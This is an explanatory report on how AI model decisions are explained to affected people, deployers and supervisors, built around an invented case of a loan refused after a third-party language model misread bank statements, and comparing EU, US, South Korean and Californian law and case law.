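# Explaining model decisions for AI governance, and what application developers are told about the models they build on

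## Who needs to know how a model decides, and what each of them needs

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why an AI model produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. The subject goes back to early expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules and could list the rules they had applied. Regulators became concerned with it once banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies began using machine-learned models to make or prepare decisions about people. Someone turned down on the basis of a model's output may want a reason, and so may the authority that oversees the bank or hospital.

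Regulators do not agree on what explainability means. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several definitions. The US banking agencies define explainability in terms of how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many laws have borrowed, asks whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A lender could meet the US definition with a technical report but fail the OECD's, because hardly any customers could understand the report.

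### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan and uploads her bank statements. The lender pays an outside company for access to a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), which turns the statements into a short summary of her income, spending and debts. The lender's own scoring model combines the summary with her application form and computes an approval probability of 0.10. The lender requires at least 0.50, so after a loan officer looks at the score, the lender sends her a refusal.

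Both parts of this arrangement are already common in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of firms' AI uses came from third parties, and 17% relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. These figures are nearly two years old and adoption was rising when the survey came out, so they may well be too low now. They also cover all uses of AI, not just lending. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe financial institutions as cautious about using AI in critical business, especially where it involves customers.

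### Where the model ends and the system begins

The loan case contains two models and one system. For present-day neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and their architecture (the structure for computing with them). It defines a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from the world and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects the parts.

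This definition of a model includes the language model's parameters (its "weights"), but not the lender's standing instructions about what to extract from a bank statement or the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The 0.50 threshold is also outside both models. If the lender lowered it to 0.05, the same applicant with the same score would get her loan, though neither model had changed. An explanation of the refusal that covers only the models therefore leaves out part of the cause.

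Lawmakers have had trouble distinguishing a model from an AI system. Sun and colleagues traced most official definitions back to a few sources, chiefly the OECD's, and found that successive OECD texts blurred the boundary further. Under a strict reading of the OECD's 2019 text, a program that produces a credit score would not be an AI system, because it has no part that acts on the world. In a bank, an employee does that by approving or refusing credit. The OECD's diagram allows a human to be that part, so the program and the employee together make up the system. The boundary can also determine who is to blame. In China's AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added around the model elicited the output.

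### Five parties

| Party | What it does | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops a model and supplies it to others | The company that sells access to the language model |
| Application developer | Builds a product on a model it did not make | The lender, which built the loan system |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its own work | The lender again, including its loan officer |
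| Affected person | Lives with the decision | The applicant |
| Supervisor | Checks whether providers and deployers meet their duties | The public authority that oversees the lender |

One company can hold several of these roles. If the lender had bought the finished loan software from another firm, that firm would be the application developer and the lender would be only a deployer.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides the roles slightly differently. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" may develop either a general-purpose model or a system, so a lender that puts its own loan system into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. The Act's term for an application developer, "downstream provider", also covers a company that builds a system on its own model. The article defines 68 terms but not "affected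 person", although its definition of AI literacy mentions such people.

### Disclosure, explanation and truth

Transparency means disclosing what a model is, how its developer made and tested it, and where it fails. An explanation is an account of why the model gave one output or how it behaves in general. A company can provide either without the other. The provider of the language model might publish hundreds of pages of test results, but the applicant would not learn from them why the lender refused her. The lender might give her a good reason without disclosing anything about its model.

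A local explanation covers a single output, such as "her existing debts lowered her score". A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, such as "the model gives debt more weight than income". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. However, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that the main users of local explanations were engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Organisations seldom passed these explanations on to the people affected by the decisions.

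If the scoring model were a short decision tree, a chain of if-then questions, the lender could print the tree. A large neural network contains no such rules. It computes each output by combining up to billions of numbers in non-linear ways, and no single number stands for a reason like "too much debt". Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that anyone with access can print all the weights and intermediate values, but for any serious problem nobody could understand the printout.

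Most explanations of such networks therefore come from a separate procedure that examines the model from outside or after the fact, so they may not be true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. People often confuse the two. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Its explanations may read very well because its training rewarded that, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation.

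In the loan case, suppose the refusal letter gives high debts as the reason, which any banker would find reasonable, but the debts hardly affected the score. It was low mainly because the language model had missed a salary payment. The applicant spends a year paying off her debts, applies again, and is refused again. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. People are less likely to challenge a bad explanation if it looks reasonable.

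Someone who reads a letter explaining a decision cannot work out by reasoning alone whether the explanation is true to how the decision was made. As Sheh and Monteath observe, any number of explanations will fit a single decision, but only one matches the process behind it. Researchers cannot check this match, called faithfulness, directly either. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change with the task and the model.

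### What each party would ask about the refusal

The applicant asks why the lender refused her and what would change the decision. A list of the factors that counted against her answers only the first question. For the second, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the lender to accept her. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this form may suit laypeople better than a technical account. In their example, a customer learns that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the average debt had been 15% lower.

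People in the customer's position might also expect to learn whether the system discriminates against certain groups, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). Answering that requires a comparison across many applicants, so an analysis of her own file can't settle it. The usual scheme assigns the customer a local explanation, but she has a global question too. *Information That Matters* (2024) presents a bank of questions based on what people with little technical knowledge said they would need to know about such a system before deciding whether to adopt it. The study also discusses their interest in the intention behind a system, which nobody can determine from a model's inputs.

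In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tries to sort these needs by distinguishing six main types of explanation. One gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. Others cover the data behind it, the steps taken to keep it fair, and the people responsible, including whom to contact for a human review. The scheme may change because the ICO's wider guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

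The loan officer mainly needs to know when to distrust the score. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim for people who make decisions with AI support as "appropriate trust", which has to include distrusting the model when it is unreliable. A probability of 0.10 is far below a threshold of 0.50, but that distance doesn't measure how reliable the model is for this applicant. A salary payment missing from the summary could produce a score as low as real poverty would. The officer needs to know the conditions under which the system goes wrong, such as irregular earnings or badly scanned statements, and needs to see the statements themselves next to the summary. Comparing the two can expose a misreading by the language model, but not a fault in the scoring model.

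According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, deployers, such as the officer's employer, ask whether a system can inform their employees' decisions and reduce costs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* reports that executives sometimes treated explainability as just a box to tick.

As application developer, the lender did not make the language model, so it has to ask what the model cannot do, how and how often it fails, and which version read these statements. The version matters because a new one might summarise the same statements differently and so change the score. Even a fixed version may do so, because a language model normally picks each next word partly by chance. Unless the lender has kept the summary and a record of the version that wrote it, it may be unable to reconstruct how it reached its refusal.

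Only the model provider can answer some of these questions. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explaining how a model used its inputs from explaining how training made it behave that way, and they value the second kind of explanation because it may suggest where else the same mistake will occur. If the language model misses salaries in one bank's statement layout, the lender would like to know which other layouts will cause trouble, but it cannot see the training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that providers may refuse to explain how they built and trained a model because they regard it as proprietary, and that most financial firms cannot afford to build a language model themselves. They also cite the Bank of England survey, in which half of respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models.

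The provider may want to find and fix faults in its model, but it won't know that a lender's summary left out a salary unless the lender reports the error. It also doesn't know the scoring model or the threshold.

The supervisor asks for evidence that the answers given to everyone else are true. If the lender wrote in the letter that 15% less debt would have meant approval, the supervisor can have the lender enter the lower figure into the scoring model and see whether the result reaches 0.50. This checks only that claim about that model. The supervisor needs other records and tests to check whether the summary was right and whether the system treats similar applicants alike. Explainability also comes in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect the finding will often be that a model is explainable to a certain extent, with the acceptable level depending on the context and on who is asking.

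### Why no single document or method will do

Suppose the lender tried to satisfy everyone with the letter it sends to the applicant. The 15% figure gives her something to act on, but it doesn't help the officer judge whether the language model read the statements correctly, and it gives the supervisor an assertion without evidence. The lender could add version numbers, error rates and validation results, but each addition would make the letter harder for the applicant to use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formal, rigorous documentation regulators and auditors demand may conflict with the simplicity end users want and the efficiency developers want.

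The provider's documentation, by contrast, can report how often the language model misreads financial documents in tests, which the lender's engineers need to know. But it cannot explain why the lender refused an application, because the provider has never seen the lender's scoring model.

Explanation methods have similar limits. A method that measures how much each input contributed to the score could show that the income figure counted heavily against the applicant. But it could not show that the figure was wrong if applied only to the scoring model, because the error happened earlier, in another company's model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that one method may not be informative enough for a complex model, and that authorities may need to require a suite of methods. But if two methods produce different reasons for the same refusal, the lender must still choose which reason to put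 in the letter, and there is no universally accepted measure of which is correct.

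## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

In many places, the law restricts what the lender can write in its refusal letter. The rules differ in what triggers the duty to explain, whether the applicant has to ask for an explanation, and how much the lender must tell her.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | What triggers the duty | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 (EU) | The company responsible for processing her data | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and a request from her | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
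| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, and a request from her | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The creditor | Any refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Companies that develop "high-impact" AI or offer services with it | Use of AI in areas such as loan screening | The main criteria behind the result, as far as technically feasible |
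| Automated-decision rules (California) | The business using the technology | A significant decision without real human involvement, and a request from her | The logic that produced the output about her |

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest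 the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person affected by an automated decision ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the company to give the same kind of information without being asked, around the time it obtains the person's data.

A company could escape all this if it only had to give its score to someone else, who then refused the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which makes the final rulings on EU law, considered that situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German case usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It wouldn't disclose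 the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and it said that its customers made the decisions.

The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score for how likely someone is to repay. The calculation was automated, and it affected her significantly because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on an agency's score, the agency has made an automated decision. The agency needs one of the three exceptions to do this lawfully, and it owes the person an explanation.

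The CJEU also saw a practical problem with counting only the lender's refusal as a decision. The agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception for this kind of scoring.

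The loan case differs from SCHUFA in that the lender computes its own score. The applicant would not have to deal with both a credit agency and a bank, so part of the court's reasoning doesn't apply. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who owns the scoring model. If the loan officer refuses nearly everyone who scores below 0.50, the applicant has a good argument that the score decided her case and the officer only passed it on. The lender's records of how often officers approve people with low scores would be useful evidence.

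### What the explanation must contain

The SCHUFA judgment left open what a company has to tell someone once the duty applies. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused the customer because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming trade secret protection.

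The company told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it showed her a score that indicated very good credit standing. Yet the assessment it had supplied to the phone operator rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the customer had already received enough information.

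The Vienna court that heard her next appeal appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's answer included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value (the formula might treat all ages from 30 to 39 alike, for example). The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

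The CJEU instead required the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, because most people couldn't use either to understand the result. The explanation must show her which of her personal data the company used. The court added that a company must give this explanation even when the processing is complex.

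So the lender can't just send the applicant a neural network's parameters, and it can't refuse to explain the decision because there are too many of them. It has to give a short, true explanation, and the court didn't prescribe a method for producing one.

It did suggest that, for credit profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender can give this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, without publishing its formula. But a counterfactual alone might not satisfy the rest of the judgment. An applicant who is told she would have been approved with €600 more income a month still doesn't know what other data the lender used.

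Counterfactuals can also be unstable. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods on properties that the AI Act's duties call for. It gives DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, 1 out of 5 for stability, so very similar applicants could receive quite different advice. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. The researchers used ChatGPT to produce the first set, then changed every score after reviewing the literature.

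The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful as well as understandable. The CJEU held that if the real profiling differed from the version the customer saw, the company had to explain how it had obtained the real result.

However, the customer gained no reliable way to test this for herself. The court did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that she has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct, but that right only lets her check the inputs. The loan applicant could discover that the lender had recorded her income wrongly, but not that the lender's stated reason was false.

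### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before this judgment, lawyers had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, in a paper titled *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished global explanations of a system from local explanations of one decision. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding. The required safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation, and they thought the legislators had left it out on purpose.

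That left the "meaningful information" that Articles 13 to 15 require companies to provide. Under Article 13, companies have to provide it when they collect the data, before they have made any decision, so they can only describe the system in general terms. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues concluded that it required no more.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were so separate. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a full enough account of how it works, together with the applicant's data, also explains her result.

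The CJEU's reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's. The court said that a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly contest it, and it used recital 71 to interpret the binding text. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The ruling settles the main question by confirming that the right exists and covers the individual decision, though Wachter and her colleagues were correct that Article 22 doesn't mention it.

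However, the right is still limited to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it, the lender can argue that it owes no such explanation.

### Trade secrets

Both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet refused to give details because they considered the details trade secrets. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret of the company or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because authorities and courts have to weigh the interests case by case.

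A company that claims secrecy must therefore give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's personal data. The court repeated a principle from the GDPR's preamble that protecting secrets should not lead a company to withhold all information.

The loan applicant can't check the explanation herself. The procedure partly makes up for this, because an authority that receives the formula can compare it with what the lender told her. But the lender can only hand over what it has, which doesn't include the language model's parameters or training data.

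### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

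In the loan case, the applicant could ask what the system contributed and what the officer did with it, without having to prove that the officer merely followed the score. This would be useful if, for instance, the officer had relied on the language model's summary and never opened the bank statements.

The right applies only to the uses in the Act's Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. If the lender had refused her because a fraud filter flagged her statements, she couldn't rely on Article 86. The only insurance the annex covers is life and health insurance, so the article doesn't apply to car insurance. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions.

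The article doesn't define "main elements". Sovrano and colleagues observe that the law treats explanations as a means of accountability and human control, while technical researchers usually treat them as descriptions of an algorithm. A list of the inputs that most affected the score would leave out the approval threshold and the officer's part in the refusal.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August.

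That reading has two problems. Article 6, which makes a credit-scoring system "high-risk", is in the postponed part. Article 111 of the text published by Osborne Clarke exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender already using its loan system could therefore argue that it owes nothing under Article 86 today and will owe nothing in 2028 if it leaves the design unchanged. This looks like the stronger argument, though a court could disagree.

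For consumer loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive will fill much of this gap when it applies from 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to a clear explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision.

### The United States: specific principal reasons

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, imposes this duty, and Regulation B sets out the details. The duty applies to any refusal of credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Businesses that apply for credit also have rights under it.

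The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can either state its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so "your score was 0.10 and we require 0.50" would be an unlawful explanation on its own.

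The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, and the commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

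The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons, and they can produce different results. Suppose an applicant receives 10 points for income and 20 for length of employment. A lender may compare her with people who only just passed. If they average 25 and 30 points, she falls short by 15 on income and by 10 on employment, so income is the main reason. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants. If they average 22 and 36, the gaps are 12 and 16, so length of employment is the main reason. When there are a dozen factors and the lender lists only about four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons she learns about.

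These methods assume a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor, which many machine-learned models don't do. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex or opaque to identify them. The Bureau added in a footnote that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate.

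Circular 2023-03 dealt with the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal that a lender can tick. The bureau said ticking the closest reason isn't enough if it doesn't accurately describe the real one. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought and where, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

Lenders should check the status of either circular before relying on it in 2026, because the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 after a change of leadership. A withdrawal would not remove the requirement to give specific, accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars only explained how the bureau read existing law.

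### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use. It requires the companies responsible to have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. That limit could matter a great deal with a large neural network, and it contrasts with the CJEU's position that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

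California's rules on automated decision-making technology became law on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties described here. A consumer will be able to ask a business about the logic of the technology, the output it produced about her and how the business used that output. The rules cover lending decisions, among others.

The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business avoids them if the person making the decision knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Many loan applicants will get nothing from the rules anyway, because the state's privacy act, on which the rules are based, exempts personal information covered by the federal financial-privacy law. That information includes much of a lender's file on a customer.

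### The applicant's two letters

Suppose the applicant earns €2,100 a month and uploaded three months of statements. The language model missed one of the three salary payments, so its summary gave her average income as €1,400. If she lived in the EU and asked for an explanation under the GDPR, a sufficient answer might read as follows.

> When you applied for a loan, we used software from another company to summarise your income, spending and debts from your bank statements. Our scoring model combined this summary with your application form and gave you a score of 0.10. We require at least 0.50. A loan officer saw the score before we refused the loan. We used an average monthly income of €1,400, monthly spending of €1,150, existing debts of €4,000 and a requested loan of €10,000. Your income lowered the score most. With a monthly income of €2,000 and no other changes, your score would have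 reached 0.50. You can tell us if any of these figures is wrong, ask a member of staff to review the decision, give us your point of view and contest the refusal.

An American lender with the same models could send a much shorter notice.

> We are unable to approve your loan application. Our principal reasons are:
>
> Income insufficient for amount of credit requested
>
> Excessive obligations in relation to income

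The notice would also include the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph about discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender.

The European letter lets her quickly see that €1,400 isn't what she earns and work out that the correct figure would have got her the loan. The American reasons are accurate in the sense Regulation B requires, because the model did score her on a low income. But she would probably conclude from them that she doesn't earn enough. Regulation B doesn't oblige the lender to tell her what income it used or what would have changed the result.

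The American lender, on the other hand, has to send its notice regardless of who made the decision. The European lender might argue that its officer made the decision, so Article 15(1)(h) does not apply. The applicant could still use the GDPR's ordinary right of access to get the personal data the lender holds about her, including the €1,400 figure. But she would have to find the error herself, without knowing how much it affected the decision.

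## What deployers and supervisors must be able to understand

The applicant might notice the wrong income in her letter, but she can't find out whether the lender's software misses other people's salaries too. The loan officer and the supervisor are better placed to find out. Separate rules cover what they must be able to understand about a system, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation.

### Outputs that a deployer can interpret

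Article 13 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could change that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to people's health, safety or rights. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input data it needs.

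A warning in the instructions that the language model often misses salaries paid in two instalments is more useful to a loan officer than a statement that the system is 94% accurate, because the officer then knows which statements to open. In the loan case the lender is both provider and deployer, so its developers would write these instructions for its loan officers. They could include such a warning only if they had tested for the problem or if the language model's provider had told them about it.

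The article sets no minimum for how much a deployer must understand. It requires as much transparency as the provider and deployer need to meet their other duties, which leaves much open to dispute. Some of the items about explanation apply only "where applicable", including a description of the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

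It would still have to make the outputs interpretable, but that may be easier than it sounds. People use a forecast of a 10% chance of rain without knowing how the weather model works, because they know what the number means and roughly how often such forecasts are right. A loan officer could use a score in the same way, without knowing why an applicant got 0.10. The wording also allows a stricter reading, on which the officer needs some account of what lowered the applicant's score, because it is otherwise hard to tell whether relying on the score is appropriate.

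The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for several of the article's requirements, including the general one on transparency. But the article doesn't name any technique or require the provider to test whether the explanations a system displays are faithful.

### An officer who can overrule the score

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide to the law, the article lists five things that the overseer must be able to do. For the loan officer, they come down to the following:

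- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation
- interpret the score correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- ignore or reverse the score in a particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

An officer needs authority and time to reverse a score or press a stop button, but doesn't need to understand the model. Knowing when to do it is harder. In the loan case, neither the score nor a chart of the inputs that lowered it would show that the salary was missing, so the officer would still have to open the statements.

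Under Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the deployer itself must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence", training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define competence or limit how many cases one person may review in an hour. A bank could give its officers 30 seconds per file and claim that a human oversees every refusal. An authority could object that this isn't effective oversight, but it would have to decide for itself how much time is enough.

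### Logs and the technical file

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs should help providers and deployers identify risks and monitor how the system performs. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, the provider has to work out what to record.

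A log of only the time, the applicant's file number and the score would not help the lender find the missing salary. The lender would also need the uploaded statements, the summary, the version of the language model and the instructions it received. Even then, the log would record only what happened. The lender would have to rerun the scoring model on the logged inputs, changing them one at a time, to find out why it produced 0.10.

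Deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that EU financial law already requires.

The supervisor gets more information than the officer does. Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, the provider must prepare a technical file containing the items listed in Annex IV of the Act. The file describes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and how its parts fit together. It also includes information about the training data, signed and dated test reports, and an assessment of the measures needed for human oversight. The file gives a global explanation of the system but doesn't have to explain any individual decision.

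The file must also describe any pre-trained components from other companies and how the provider used or modified them. The lender can record which language model it chose, what instructions it gave the model and how well the summaries performed in its own tests, but not what data the model learned from.

For a bank's credit-scoring system, the national financial supervisor is normally the authority that can demand this file. It can also obtain the provider's training and testing data. If documents and tests are not enough, it can ask for the source code. That may not help much with a neural network, because the code mostly specifies the arithmetic, and the behaviour depends on the trained parameters.

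### Missing standards and later dates

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would normally spell out what vague terms such as "sufficiently transparent" mean in technical detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, planned a single standard, EN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight. They missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards, and the delay was one of the main reasons the Commission gave for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties.

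The postponement came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July 2026 and which took effect three days later. Articles 12 to 14 and the duty to prepare the technical file now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law also simplifies the documentation duties of small and medium-sized companies and of somewhat larger ones.

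Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, but they have to show by other means that their system meets the requirements. If the standards are late again, each provider will have to decide what a deployer needs to understand, and supervisors will have to judge those decisions case by case.

### How American supervisors treat a scoring model

Bank supervisors were asking about models long before the AI Act. From 2011, the main US document was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on managing the risks of models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

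The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from relying on a model, and it is mainly concerned with harm to the bank. The bank may lose a great deal of money if a model approves thousands of people who can't repay, but it loses only a little interest if the model wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant. Fair-lending and consumer laws protect the applicant, but a bank could follow good model-risk practice and still treat her badly.

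Validation, the process of checking whether a model works as expected, has three parts.

Reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining how the bank designed it, including its assumptions, its data and the tests its developers ran. They can evaluate the theory behind some models, but neural networks don't have much of one. For these, the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

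Benchmarking lets a bank check a model that it can't fully explain. The bank could run a simple scorecard on the same applications as its neural network. If the network approves far more people with irregular earnings than the scorecard does, the bank can examine those approvals. If the two agree, both may still be wrong for the same reason, such as an incorrect income figure from the language model.

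Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. If the bank expected 50 of 1,000 borrowers to default and 90 did, something is wrong, even if nobody can explain the individual scores. This works badly for refusals. The bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the applicant with the missing salary wouldn't appear in its figures as an error.

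Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, data or the market change. A bank might find, for instance, that average incomes in its applications fell suddenly in the week a large employer changed how it labels salary payments.

The regulators also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. How much of all this a bank does depends on the model's importance. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and monitor its performance.

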